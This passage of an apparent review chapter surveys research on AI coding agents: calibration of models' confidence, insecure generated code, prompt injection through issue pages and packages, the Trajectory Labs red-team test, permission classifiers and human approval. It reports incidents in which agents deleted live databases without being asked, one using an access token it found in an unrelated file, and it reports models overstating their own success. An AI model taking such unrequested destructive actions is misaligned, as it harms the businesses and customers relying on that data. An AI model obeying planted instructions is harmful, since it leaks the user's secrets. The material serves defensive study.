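*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) defines calibration error and the Brier score. Calibration error groups changes by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups. It doesn't distinguish between the last two agents. The ranking score, usually called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct change gets a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Confidence assigned at random scores 0.50 on average. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) similarly argues that confidence scores are unfit for making decisions if they don't distinguish between individual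 changes.

### How well confidence predicts correct code

Models' confidence estimates have been poor on both counts when measured. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A fresh copy of the same model then read each patch and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Ranking score |
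|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Some of the gap may come from flaws in the benchmark, since OpenAI's audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. If the benchmark wrongly rejected correct patches on 30 of the 100 tasks, the most favorable case for the models, their true success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%. All three models would still be overconfident, though Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly.

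Seeing the patch seems to make the models' estimates worse. They ranked tasks slightly better before any code existed, although the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. On one task, a model initially estimated a 45% chance of success because it lacked the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Agreement between models was also a poor guide to accuracy. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

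Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.24 and improved its ranking score from 0.55 to 0.64. Asking GPT-5.2-Codex to do this only lowered all its estimates by about the same amount, which a team could do by subtracting a fixed number.

Newer models have replaced these three. As models succeed more often, the gap between their estimated and actual success rates will shrink, even if the estimates get no better at picking out failures. So a vendor's claim that a new model is better calibrated means little without a ranking score.

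Other measurements support this conclusion. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested four small open models with 17 measures of uncertainty in the generated code, many of them based on the probabilities that a model assigns to each token (a short piece of text). The best measure for each model and benchmark reached a ranking score of only 0.60 to 0.70, and no measure was best in every case. Adjusting the uncertainty scores to match the observed success rates made them better calibrated, but they then predicted little more than the average pass rate, so they did little to distinguish correct code from incorrect code.

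The security study found that code with a stated confidence of 80% or more was secure far less often than that figure suggests. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which covers agents in general, also found overconfidence, but describes the confidence figures as useful for ranking, though not as probabilities.

### Does showing uncertainty change what programmers do?

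There is little direct evidence on this. O'Brien and colleagues mention research showing that marking likely errors can draw programmers' attention to them, and a study in which highlighting tokens by their probability did not change behaviour. Rathnasuriya and Yang's results suggest that such highlighting would often miss the error, which may explain the lack of change. In wrong programs, the model's confidence was often high even where it was lowest. The shop's faulty check is an ordinary line of code, and a model could easily assign a high probability to every token in it.

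A general figure may reassure people without making them check more. O'Brien and colleagues analysed 527 accounts in which researchers described using AI to write code. The researchers' confidence in their evaluation of the code was not reliably linked to the checks they described, but was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

A specific warning, such as "Not tested with two refunds on one order", is probably more useful than a general statement of confidence, because it requires no calibration and a reviewer can act on it within minutes. Rahman and colleagues want review tools to display unresolved uncertainty and to separate what an agent claims from what a person has confirmed.

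Teams can also act on confidence estimates automatically, merging changes above some threshold and sending the rest to a reviewer. The estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected were too poor for this. A rule that accepted every patch rated at 70% or more would have let through 72% of the failing patches when the ratings came from an ordinary check, and 45% when they came from a check that looked for bugs.

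## Security of the code and of the tool

A coding agent creates two security risks. An attacker could exploit the code it writes, which matters to everyone who uses the finished program. An attacker could also use the agent to harm the person running it, even before anyone merges its code. These risks mostly need different defences, and a team can handle one well and the other badly.

### Code that works for the wrong person

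Suppose the shop's refund code now has the correct limit, *R* + *r* ≤ *P*. An employee opens an order and enters 60, the browser sends the order number and the amount to the shop's server, and the server pays. Every test logs in as an employee and passes. But the server never checks who sent the request. A customer who works out what the browser sends can refund their own orders and keep the goods. The fix is a single check that the sender is an employee with permission to make refunds.

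A proof wouldn't have caught this either, because the refund specification requires the program to pay every claim within the limit, no matter who sends it. A program that rejected a stranger's claim within the limit would violate the specification.

Ordinary tests check that a program does what its users want, while security tests try to make it do something that nobody should be able to do. Requests for code rarely list such actions. Testing only for security is also misleading, because a program that refuses every user would pass. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a small function that stores a user's settings, such as preferred languages, in a web header. One model's version worked but let an attacker add extra header lines. With security guidance, the same model wrote a version that blocked the attack but also rejected ordinary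 users with more than one language. The most useful evaluations therefore test function and security on the same code.

### People working with an assistant

The best-known early experiment is by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* They gave 47 participants, mostly students, five programming tasks with security risks. Of these participants, 33 could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, and they wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. On a database task, 36% of them left the program open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others. In SQL injection, text that a user types into a form runs as a database command. On average, participants with the assistant were also more confident that their answers were secure.

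The control group had only 14 people, so its 7% represents one person. When the researchers pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference in security just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Later experiments have not found the same harm. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build part of a web application with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version, or no AI. Security did not differ significantly between the groups, though the study was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect. Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which compared engineers who trained before AI tools arrived with those who trained after, found no reliable link between experience and security.

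In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers do one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. Copilot helped them write working code but did not make it significantly more secure. Although the researchers had said they would assess security, only two participants mentioned it in their prompts, and many did not realise that their final code was insecure. The overconfidence that Perry and colleagues found may therefore persist with newer models. However, the evidence that assistants make people's code less secure now looks weak.

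### Agents tested on function and security together

Agents write far more of the program than these assistants did, so the way they write code matters more. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the working server programs that models wrote were exploitable. Models have since become much better at writing code that works. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a study, funded by the security company Checkmarx, that tested four models on 200 tasks. The models solved 83–95% of the tasks, compared with 44–61% for an earlier generation, but only 24–36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that each task was designed to invite.

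Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent test, *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and asked agents to rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. Each vulnerability gave three tasks, from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of the project. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and replayed an attack against it. The six agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but code that was also secure in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the best result. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a similar best result, 23.8%, from a different benchmark of 105 tasks in C and C++.

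The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of weakness. These are averages over all six:

| Weakness | What a secure program has to do | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Stay within its own memory | 34.3% |
| Injection | Treat a user's text as data, never as a command | 23.9% |
| Access control | Check who may do what | 18.3% |
| Forged server requests | Refuse to contact addresses that an attacker picks | 2.4% |
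| Information exposure | Withhold data that the user shouldn't see | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the source of the missing rule. A careful programmer can tell from the code that it needs a memory check, but cannot tell which data the shop wants to hide or which employees may give refunds, so somebody has to state those rules.

These low rates come from tasks built around places where the original code had a serious flaw, and the selection favoured difficult cases. They therefore don't mean that three quarters of agents' everyday code is insecure. On the 119 much smaller tasks that Al Mamun and Uddin used, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and a security-focused prompt produced working, secure code about 87% of the time.

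Results from Veracode (2026), a company that sells security testing, fall in between, with an average pass rate of 62% for 18 models and 73% for the best two. Veracode tested only for security. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, notes that the average had risen from 56% and that nearly all the improvement was in one of the four kinds of flaw tested. Models still passed only 18% of the tests for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script that runs in other people's browsers.

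Two figures from real projects differ even more, but they may describe similarly flawed code, because one counts files and the other counts applications. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a scan of 7,703 AI-written files on GitHub that found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 200 applications, built mostly by describing them to an AI, that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90%. If 12.1% of files have a flaw and the flaws are independent, an application with 20 files has a 92% chance of containing at least one.

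### Secure defaults and scanning

The simplest defence is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues reran four of their agents with one extra sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The share of results that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by about 16 percentage points for two other models, but by only one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agents still almost never handled information exposure or forged server requests correctly. A general reminder helps a model use knowledge it already has, but it doesn't include the shop's own rules, so the shop would still have to write down who may give refunds.

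Adding security requirements to a prompt can have side effects. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had two agents build 100 web applications each, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an added paragraph of security requirements, such as safe password storage and checks that users can act only on their own data. With the added paragraph, scanners reported about a third fewer problems, and serious problems in the applications' own code fell by nearly half. But the number of outside packages that the applications declared roughly doubled, partly because the agents added login features to applications that had no users. As a result, the number of serious warnings about vulnerable packages was higher than with the ordinary prompt, although the packages were no worse on average.

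Teams should include such requirements in every request, because agents don't seem to learn from being corrected. In *PRECEPT* (2026), after fixing a vulnerability, Claude Code wrote the same type again in 25.6% of later tasks, compared with 27.5% when it hadn't fixed one first. For Qwen Code, the rate was slightly higher after a fix, at 29.2% compared with 25.4%.

Scanners catch some of what remains, but a clean report may only mean that the scanner can't find much. In Andročec's experiment, static analysis reported about seven problems per application in Python and JavaScript and 0.6 in PHP. The lower PHP figure may reflect weaker scanning rather than safer code. The dedicated PHP scanner produced four findings across 60 applications, and no tool checked the PHP packages for known vulnerabilities. Scanners also raise false alarms, and Andročec set aside 11% of all findings as probably false.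 None of the scanners could check code against a particular shop's rules about who is allowed to give refunds.

Reviewing code with a different AI model from the one that wrote it should help, since different agents can succeed on different tasks. The best of Wu and colleagues' six agents succeeded on 25.1% of the tasks, but 44% of the tasks had at least one agent succeed. Adding a reviewer also means more reports to read. Justin Cappos, a professor quoted in NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*, thinks AI security tools have done better than expected but describes many AI-generated bug reports as "a lot of junk".

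### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Prompt injection is an attack on the agent itself. Suppose an engineer asks the shop's agent to fix a bug reported on the project's public issue page. The report ends with an instruction for AI tools to include the payment system's password in their reply. If the agent obeys, anyone who reads the page has the password, even if the bug fix is flawless. A web page, a code comment or a package's documentation can contain the same kind of instruction.

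The attack is possible because the model receives the engineer's request and the bug report as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between instructions and data. Jha and colleagues sort the defences into three groups: training the model to ignore instructions in outside material, screening that material for suspicious text, and designing the system so that an injected instruction has little effect. Training and screening will always miss some attacks because they depend on judging which sentences are illegitimate instructions. This is especially hard in software projects, where documentation contains many legitimate instructions, such as "run this command to install".

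System design can limit an attack without anyone having to recognise it. With isolation, for example, one component can read the bug report and pass on only the name of the faulty file, so that the component that runs commands never sees the attacker's sentence. Keeping the payment password away from the agent is even simpler and prevents the agent from leaking it. Sandboxes and permission prompts also limit the damage. According to Jha and colleagues, researchers have tested isolation mainly on general office-style tasks and not on codebases, where an agent often needs the full text.

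Screening also misses attacks that contain no instruction. An attacker can publish a plausible but insecure code example, and an agent looking for guidance may copy it. The copied flaw looks like one of the agent's own mistakes, so the defences against it are the scans and security tests that a team needs for those mistakes anyway.

### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a combination of defences. When the agent fetches a web page or file, a screening program checks it for attempts to take control of the agent and adds a warning to what the model reads. A second check compares each action with what the user asked for.

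Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test this against prompt injection and published the results in August 2026. Trajectory Labs used July versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. It tried each scenario ten times, for a total of 720 attempts per model. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data.

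| Agent | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models without added safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03% |

The test shows very little about Anthropic's screening, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it means two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The Codex figures are better evidence that an added check can help, because Codex's review mode prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that worked without it.

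The lack of successful attacks also doesn't show that the risk is zero. Ten tries at one scenario are not independent tests, so the effective sample size is closer to 72 than to 720. If 4% of all such scenarios could defeat the agent, a random sample of 72 would have about a one in twenty chance of containing none of them. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works on the current one. According to an analysis cited by Jha and colleagues, tests with fixed attacks overstate how robust defences are.

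Anthropic has an obvious interest in a comparison that its own product wins, although it discloses several limits. The test used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, so it did not cover the safeguards built into either company's connection, and OpenAI had updated Auto-review before Anthropic published. Both companies have since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol, so the figures from July 2026 don't show which agent is safer now.

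### Packages and extensions

An attacker can also reach an agent's user through software the agent installs. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Usually the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But if a model keeps inventing the same name, an attacker can register a package under it, and the next agent that tries to install it will get the attacker's code. Packages can run scripts during installation, so the code may do damage before any test or review.

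Checking that a package exists is no defence once an attacker has published one under that name. It is safer to let the agent install only packages from an approved list and have a person review each new one, including who publishes it and how long they have done so. The list must also cover indirect dependencies. Andročec cites a finding that installing one package from npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, means trusting an average of 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

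Genuine packages and extensions can also become malicious, as happened in July 2025 to Amazon's Q Developer extension, which adds a coding agent to a popular code editor. Amazon's build system used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that had wider permissions than it needed. An attacker obtained the token and used it to add code to the extension's public codebase. The code contained instructions for the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon's release process then sent it to users in version 1.84.0, but a syntax error stopped it from running. After outside researchers reported the problem, Amazon revoked and replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

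Dependency pinning would have protected some users. A team that pins its dependencies records the exact version of each one, usually with a checksum, a short code that changes if the contents do. The team then gets new versions only when it decides to, so it could have skipped the malicious version, 1.84.0. But pinning also delays security fixes, and a team that had pinned 1.84.0 would have kept it. Pinning does not protect against an invented package either, since the team would pin the attacker's code.

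A signed build record identifies the source code and build system that produced a release, and has a digital signature that users' tools can check. Checking it exposes a package that an attacker built elsewhere and uploaded under a trusted name. It would not have exposed the malicious Amazon release, because Amazon's own system built that release from Amazon's own codebase, so the record would have been accurate. A token with narrower permissions would have kept the attacker out. The malicious instructions, unlike Thompson's back door, were in the public source code, where anyone who read the changes before the release could have seen them.

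## Human approval of an agent's actions

Code review covers the code an agent submits, but not the actions it takes while writing that code. Suppose the shop's agent is repairing the refund check and needs a clean set of test orders. It runs a command to empty the orders table, but an old setting on the engineer's laptop points the command at the live database, and the shop loses every order it has taken. The agent then opens a pull request with a correct refund check and a good test, so even a careful reviewer would find nothing wrong with it. The pull request also would not show a command that sent the payment password to an outside website.

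Approving an agent's action also differs from reviewing a finished change, which a reviewer can set aside and return to later. The approver has to predict what the action will do, usually in the middle of other work, and may have no way to reverse it.

### One permission request

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent handles a command like the one that empties the orders table:

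1. The agent proposes the command, which doesn't run yet.
2. The program around the model compares the command with fixed rules. Reading and searching files goes ahead, as does anything on the user's always-allow list.
3. In auto mode, edits to files inside the project go ahead too, because the project's version history can undo them.
4. Other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, wait for a decision. In manual mode a person gets a prompt. In auto mode a classifier, which is a second AI model, decides.
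5. After a yes, the command runs and the agent reads the output. After a no, the agent looks for another way. In auto mode, three refusals in a row or 20 in a session bring in the person.

The prompt at step 4 often contains too little information to judge the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products show the raw command on a single line. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", a routine command for deleting old build files. Each project defines what the command deletes. In one of their two test projects it deletes files that the next build recreates, and in the other it deletes the source code and its history, but the prompt would look the same in both.

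*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them the user approved a prompt that didn't reveal the command's effect, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle approval prompts. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to allow read-only actions. That preference makes sense for preventing deletion but not leaks, since opening a file of passwords is also a read-only action.

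Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic. This difference could arise even if users considered every prompt carefully, because most commands are harmless and people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another design. Many users avoid the prompts altogether, which is stronger evidence of inattention. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

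### Alternatives to asking a person

Fixed rules allow or refuse an action by matching its text, which makes them fast and predictable. They fail when one rule allows too much. Many Claude Code users have a rule that allows any command starting with "python", and a Python program can do almost anything the user running it can, including emptying a database table.

A classifier compares the action with what the user asked for. Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve the action, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain a prompt injection. The drawback is that if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the number in a search or guessed it.

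A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program or agent can reach, would prevent access to the shop's live database. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone must configure each new capability and anything that requires access to the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation.

When an agent has narrow credentials, the system it connects to blocks any action those credentials don't permit. For example, if the agent's database password only permits reading live orders, the database rejects a command to delete them, no matter who approved it.

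Undo instead lets some mistakes happen and then reverses them. The simplest forms are backups and delayed deletion. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a more elaborate one called Caper, which takes a snapshot of the agent's container before running a command in it. Caper records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and where it tried to connect. A separate AI model reads a short report of these effects and either keeps the result or restores the snapshot.

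Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. The agent did harm in 7.8% of them with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. On 102 matching tasks with a harmless tool, Caper wrongly blocked one command. Restoring a snapshot can't recall data that has already left the container, so Caper keeps the network off while a command runs. An agent that has to contact a live payment service therefore needs some other protection.

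### Testers against a classifier

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic compared its classifier with human approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The classifier judged the same commands.

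| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the person added almost nothing. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They caught six, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

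The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Part of the drop might be because the testers who got through that many prompts differed from the rest, but it fits older research in which people paid less attention to a warning the more often they saw it.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was about to change its default, so it had an interest in this result. Small flaws in the design can't explain a gap of 800 to 6, though a set of commands that happened to suit the classifier could have widened it. A more serious weakness is that the testers weren't working on their own code and lost nothing by approving a deletion, so they probably looked less carefully than someone whose own orders table was at stake.

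People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the task called for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. The prompts described each action in plain language, bad actions were common, and the session took about 11 minutes on average. Developers have none of these advantages in a working day, so Anthropic's figure is probably closer to how they perform, but Yan's result suggests that people are capable of the job.

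Yan also had some participants write standing rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far. Participants chose "ask me" for four in five rules, and when the assistant then asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went too far.

### When the classifier is wrong

Anthropic's experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% even though it would have made the agent useless. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real sessions, which is a small nuisance. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%.

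In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let an agent overwrite the project's history.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found far higher error rates when requests were vague. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code jobs such as deleting old files from a series of experiments, without mentioning that only the user's own files could be deleted. The three products' automatic checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization, and blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of the permitted ones. Statistically, the checkers did no better than if they had ignored whether an action was permitted.

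Stronger models didn't fix this. Replacing Claude Code's checker with Claude Opus 5.5 cut wrongly approved actions from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the model declined to give a verdict, which Claude Code treats as a denial. On a second set of tasks, the change increased the number of permitted actions blocked from 23 to 134 out of 224.

The checkers did better when the request included a sentence stating whose files the agent could delete, and where. They then approved between 8% and 26% of the actions that went too far, and blocked only 2% or 3% of the permitted ones. When the agents repeated the whole jobs with that sentence included, they proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 runs. The refund problem also arose from a condition that the manager never wrote down. The person who makes a request often knows its unstated limits, which is a good reason to involve that person. But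 asking about those limits once, before the job starts, seems to work much better than asking about each command.

Anthropic's records of real use favour the classifier, though less decisively than its experiment does. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so people who work on riskier systems may have preferred manual approval, which could explain some of the gap.

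### Careful with code but not with commands

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found little sign that developers who review code carefully are also careful about approving actions. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents generated. Of these, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance.

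The survey asked about seven kinds of action, so "at least one" is an easy threshold to meet, and approving a familiar test command without a close look is reasonable. The figures for individual kinds of action are more worrying. About 21% often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without checking the request closely, and 36% did the same for access to the internet or outside services. Only 20% kept or audited a log of what their agents did, so most would struggle to find out afterwards what the agents had done.

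Knowing about the risk didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts. Developers who inspected line-by-line code changes did look more closely at some actions, including destructive commands. All of these findings are self-reported, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

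Developers in the survey also said what would make them willing to give agents more freedom. In two thirds of the 175 usable answers, they wanted agents that get the work right. One respondent wanted autonomy to be "bounded, observable and reversible", and in 59% of the answers developers asked for at least one of those three. A bounded agent can access only what the job needs, an observable one leaves a record that people can follow, and a reversible one makes changes that people can undo. Boundaries and reversibility have the advantage of working even when nobody is paying attention.

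### Why asking more often can be less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models attention as something that approval requests use up. The chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *n* is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far and *C* is the number they can handle before tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests, 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

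An AI model gives each action a risk score, and the system asks the reviewer about every action above some threshold. If the threshold is too high, dangerous actions run without anyone seeing them. If it is too low, the reviewer is worn out by the time the dangerous ones arrive. Turan simulated this with 125 actions, about two thirds of them dangerous:

| Requests before tiring (*C*) | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if the system asks about all |
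|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, asking for approval of every action worked worse than asking about only some. An attacker can exploit this by hiding one malicious command among many harmless ones. In the simulation, after 50 harmless commands, a system that asked about 88% of routine actions let the malicious command through 40% of the time, while one that asked about 26% stopped it every time.

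These results follow from the assumed formula, and no human reviewer took part. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only 17% at their best. Asking about fewer actions can still be safer with a less accurate reviewer. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day and 10 are dangerous. If the system asks about 20 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, a person who catches 17% stops 1.4 of them on average. If it asks about all 200, and the person catches 17% for the first 50 and 5% after that, the average catch rate is 8% and the person stops only 0.8. In both cases, more than eight of the 10 dangerous actions still run on average.

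*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which also simulated tired reviewers, concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones matter. Even then, people may not do better. In one version of Yan's experiment, an AI model handled eight harmless actions by itself and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than those who decided on all 18 actions. Such a short session may not have tired anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a full working day.

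Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with its experiment if such reviews are rare and the reviewer is prepared, but the experiment didn't test reviews under those conditions.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage their bookings. Both sides have published accounts. The founder's is Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and the hosting company Railway's is Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together they give this sequence:

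1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing.
2. It ran into credentials that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole Railway account.
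4. It sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, which it had assumed belonged only to staging. The volume held the live data.
5. Railway's interface for programs carried out the deletion at once. The same deletion through Railway's website would have waited 48 hours.

The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

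Written instructions didn't prevent this. The agent's rules forbade destructive git commands that the user hadn't requested, and the agent later cited this as a rule it had broken.

A permission prompt might have helped, because a deletion was an odd step in the middle of that job. But the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and nothing showed that it held live data. Two months earlier, the engineer Alexey Grigorev had watched an agent do something similar and let it continue. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes asking Claude Code to remove some duplicate cloud resources. The agent announced that it would use "terraform destroy", which removes everything listed in a particular file. Unlike Anthropic's testers, Grigorev owned the system and had a great deal to lose. But the plan "looked logical", and Grigorev hadn't noticed that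 the agent had replaced the file with an older one that listed a live course website. The command wiped out two and a half years of students' work, which Amazon restored a day later.

Of the possible safeguards, a narrower token would most clearly have stopped the PocketOS deletion. Crane complains that all of Railway's tokens had full powers, while Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed but the site didn't make the choice obvious. They agree that this one could do anything in the account. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but PocketOS needed this token to manage its domains, presumably including those of the live service, so a limit to one project or environment might still have covered the live volume. If the token had instead been limited by type of operation, allowing changes to domains but not to storage, Railway would have refused the request wherever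 the volume was.

Delayed deletion would have been nearly as good. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to requests from programs and now delays the deletion of backups too. If both delays had been in place before April, the agent could still have sent its request, but Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes, which would have left almost two days to cancel the deletion.

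## Human review of AI-written code

An agent that runs no harmful commands can still submit a faulty change, and code review is usually the last time a person looks at it. Besides looking for defects, the reviewer judges whether the design suits the rest of the codebase, learns how the new code works, and takes on some responsibility for it by approving it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research by Bacchelli and Bird, who found that developers review code mainly to catch defects, but that sharing knowledge and keeping the team informed matter just as much.

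A careful reviewer of the shop's refund change might have spotted the faulty check. Even a reviewer who missed it would have learned where the program limits refunds, and might have asked why that rule wasn't kept with the shop's other accounting rules. That reviewer would then have known where to look when the shop noticed the missing 20.

Review takes time. Suppose a team has 25 hours a week for review and produces 25 changes a week, so each change gets an hour. If agents triple the number of changes, either each one gets 20 minutes or 50 have to wait. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, which builds a theory of review from practitioners' articles and Reddit threads, describes shallower reading as the most common reaction. Tired reviewers then lose the motivation to review well, which makes their reading even shallower.

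Shallow reading lets more defects through, but tests and scanners can catch some of those. It probably does more harm to the other purposes of review, because judging a design, spreading knowledge and taking ownership all require somebody to understand the change. As one practitioner put it, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". These losses are also easier to overlook than a missed defect, which eventually leads to a complaint. A team may not discover that nobody understands its refund code until somebody has to change it. Junior engineers, who learn from senior colleagues' comments on their changes, also learn less.

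### More changes than people can read

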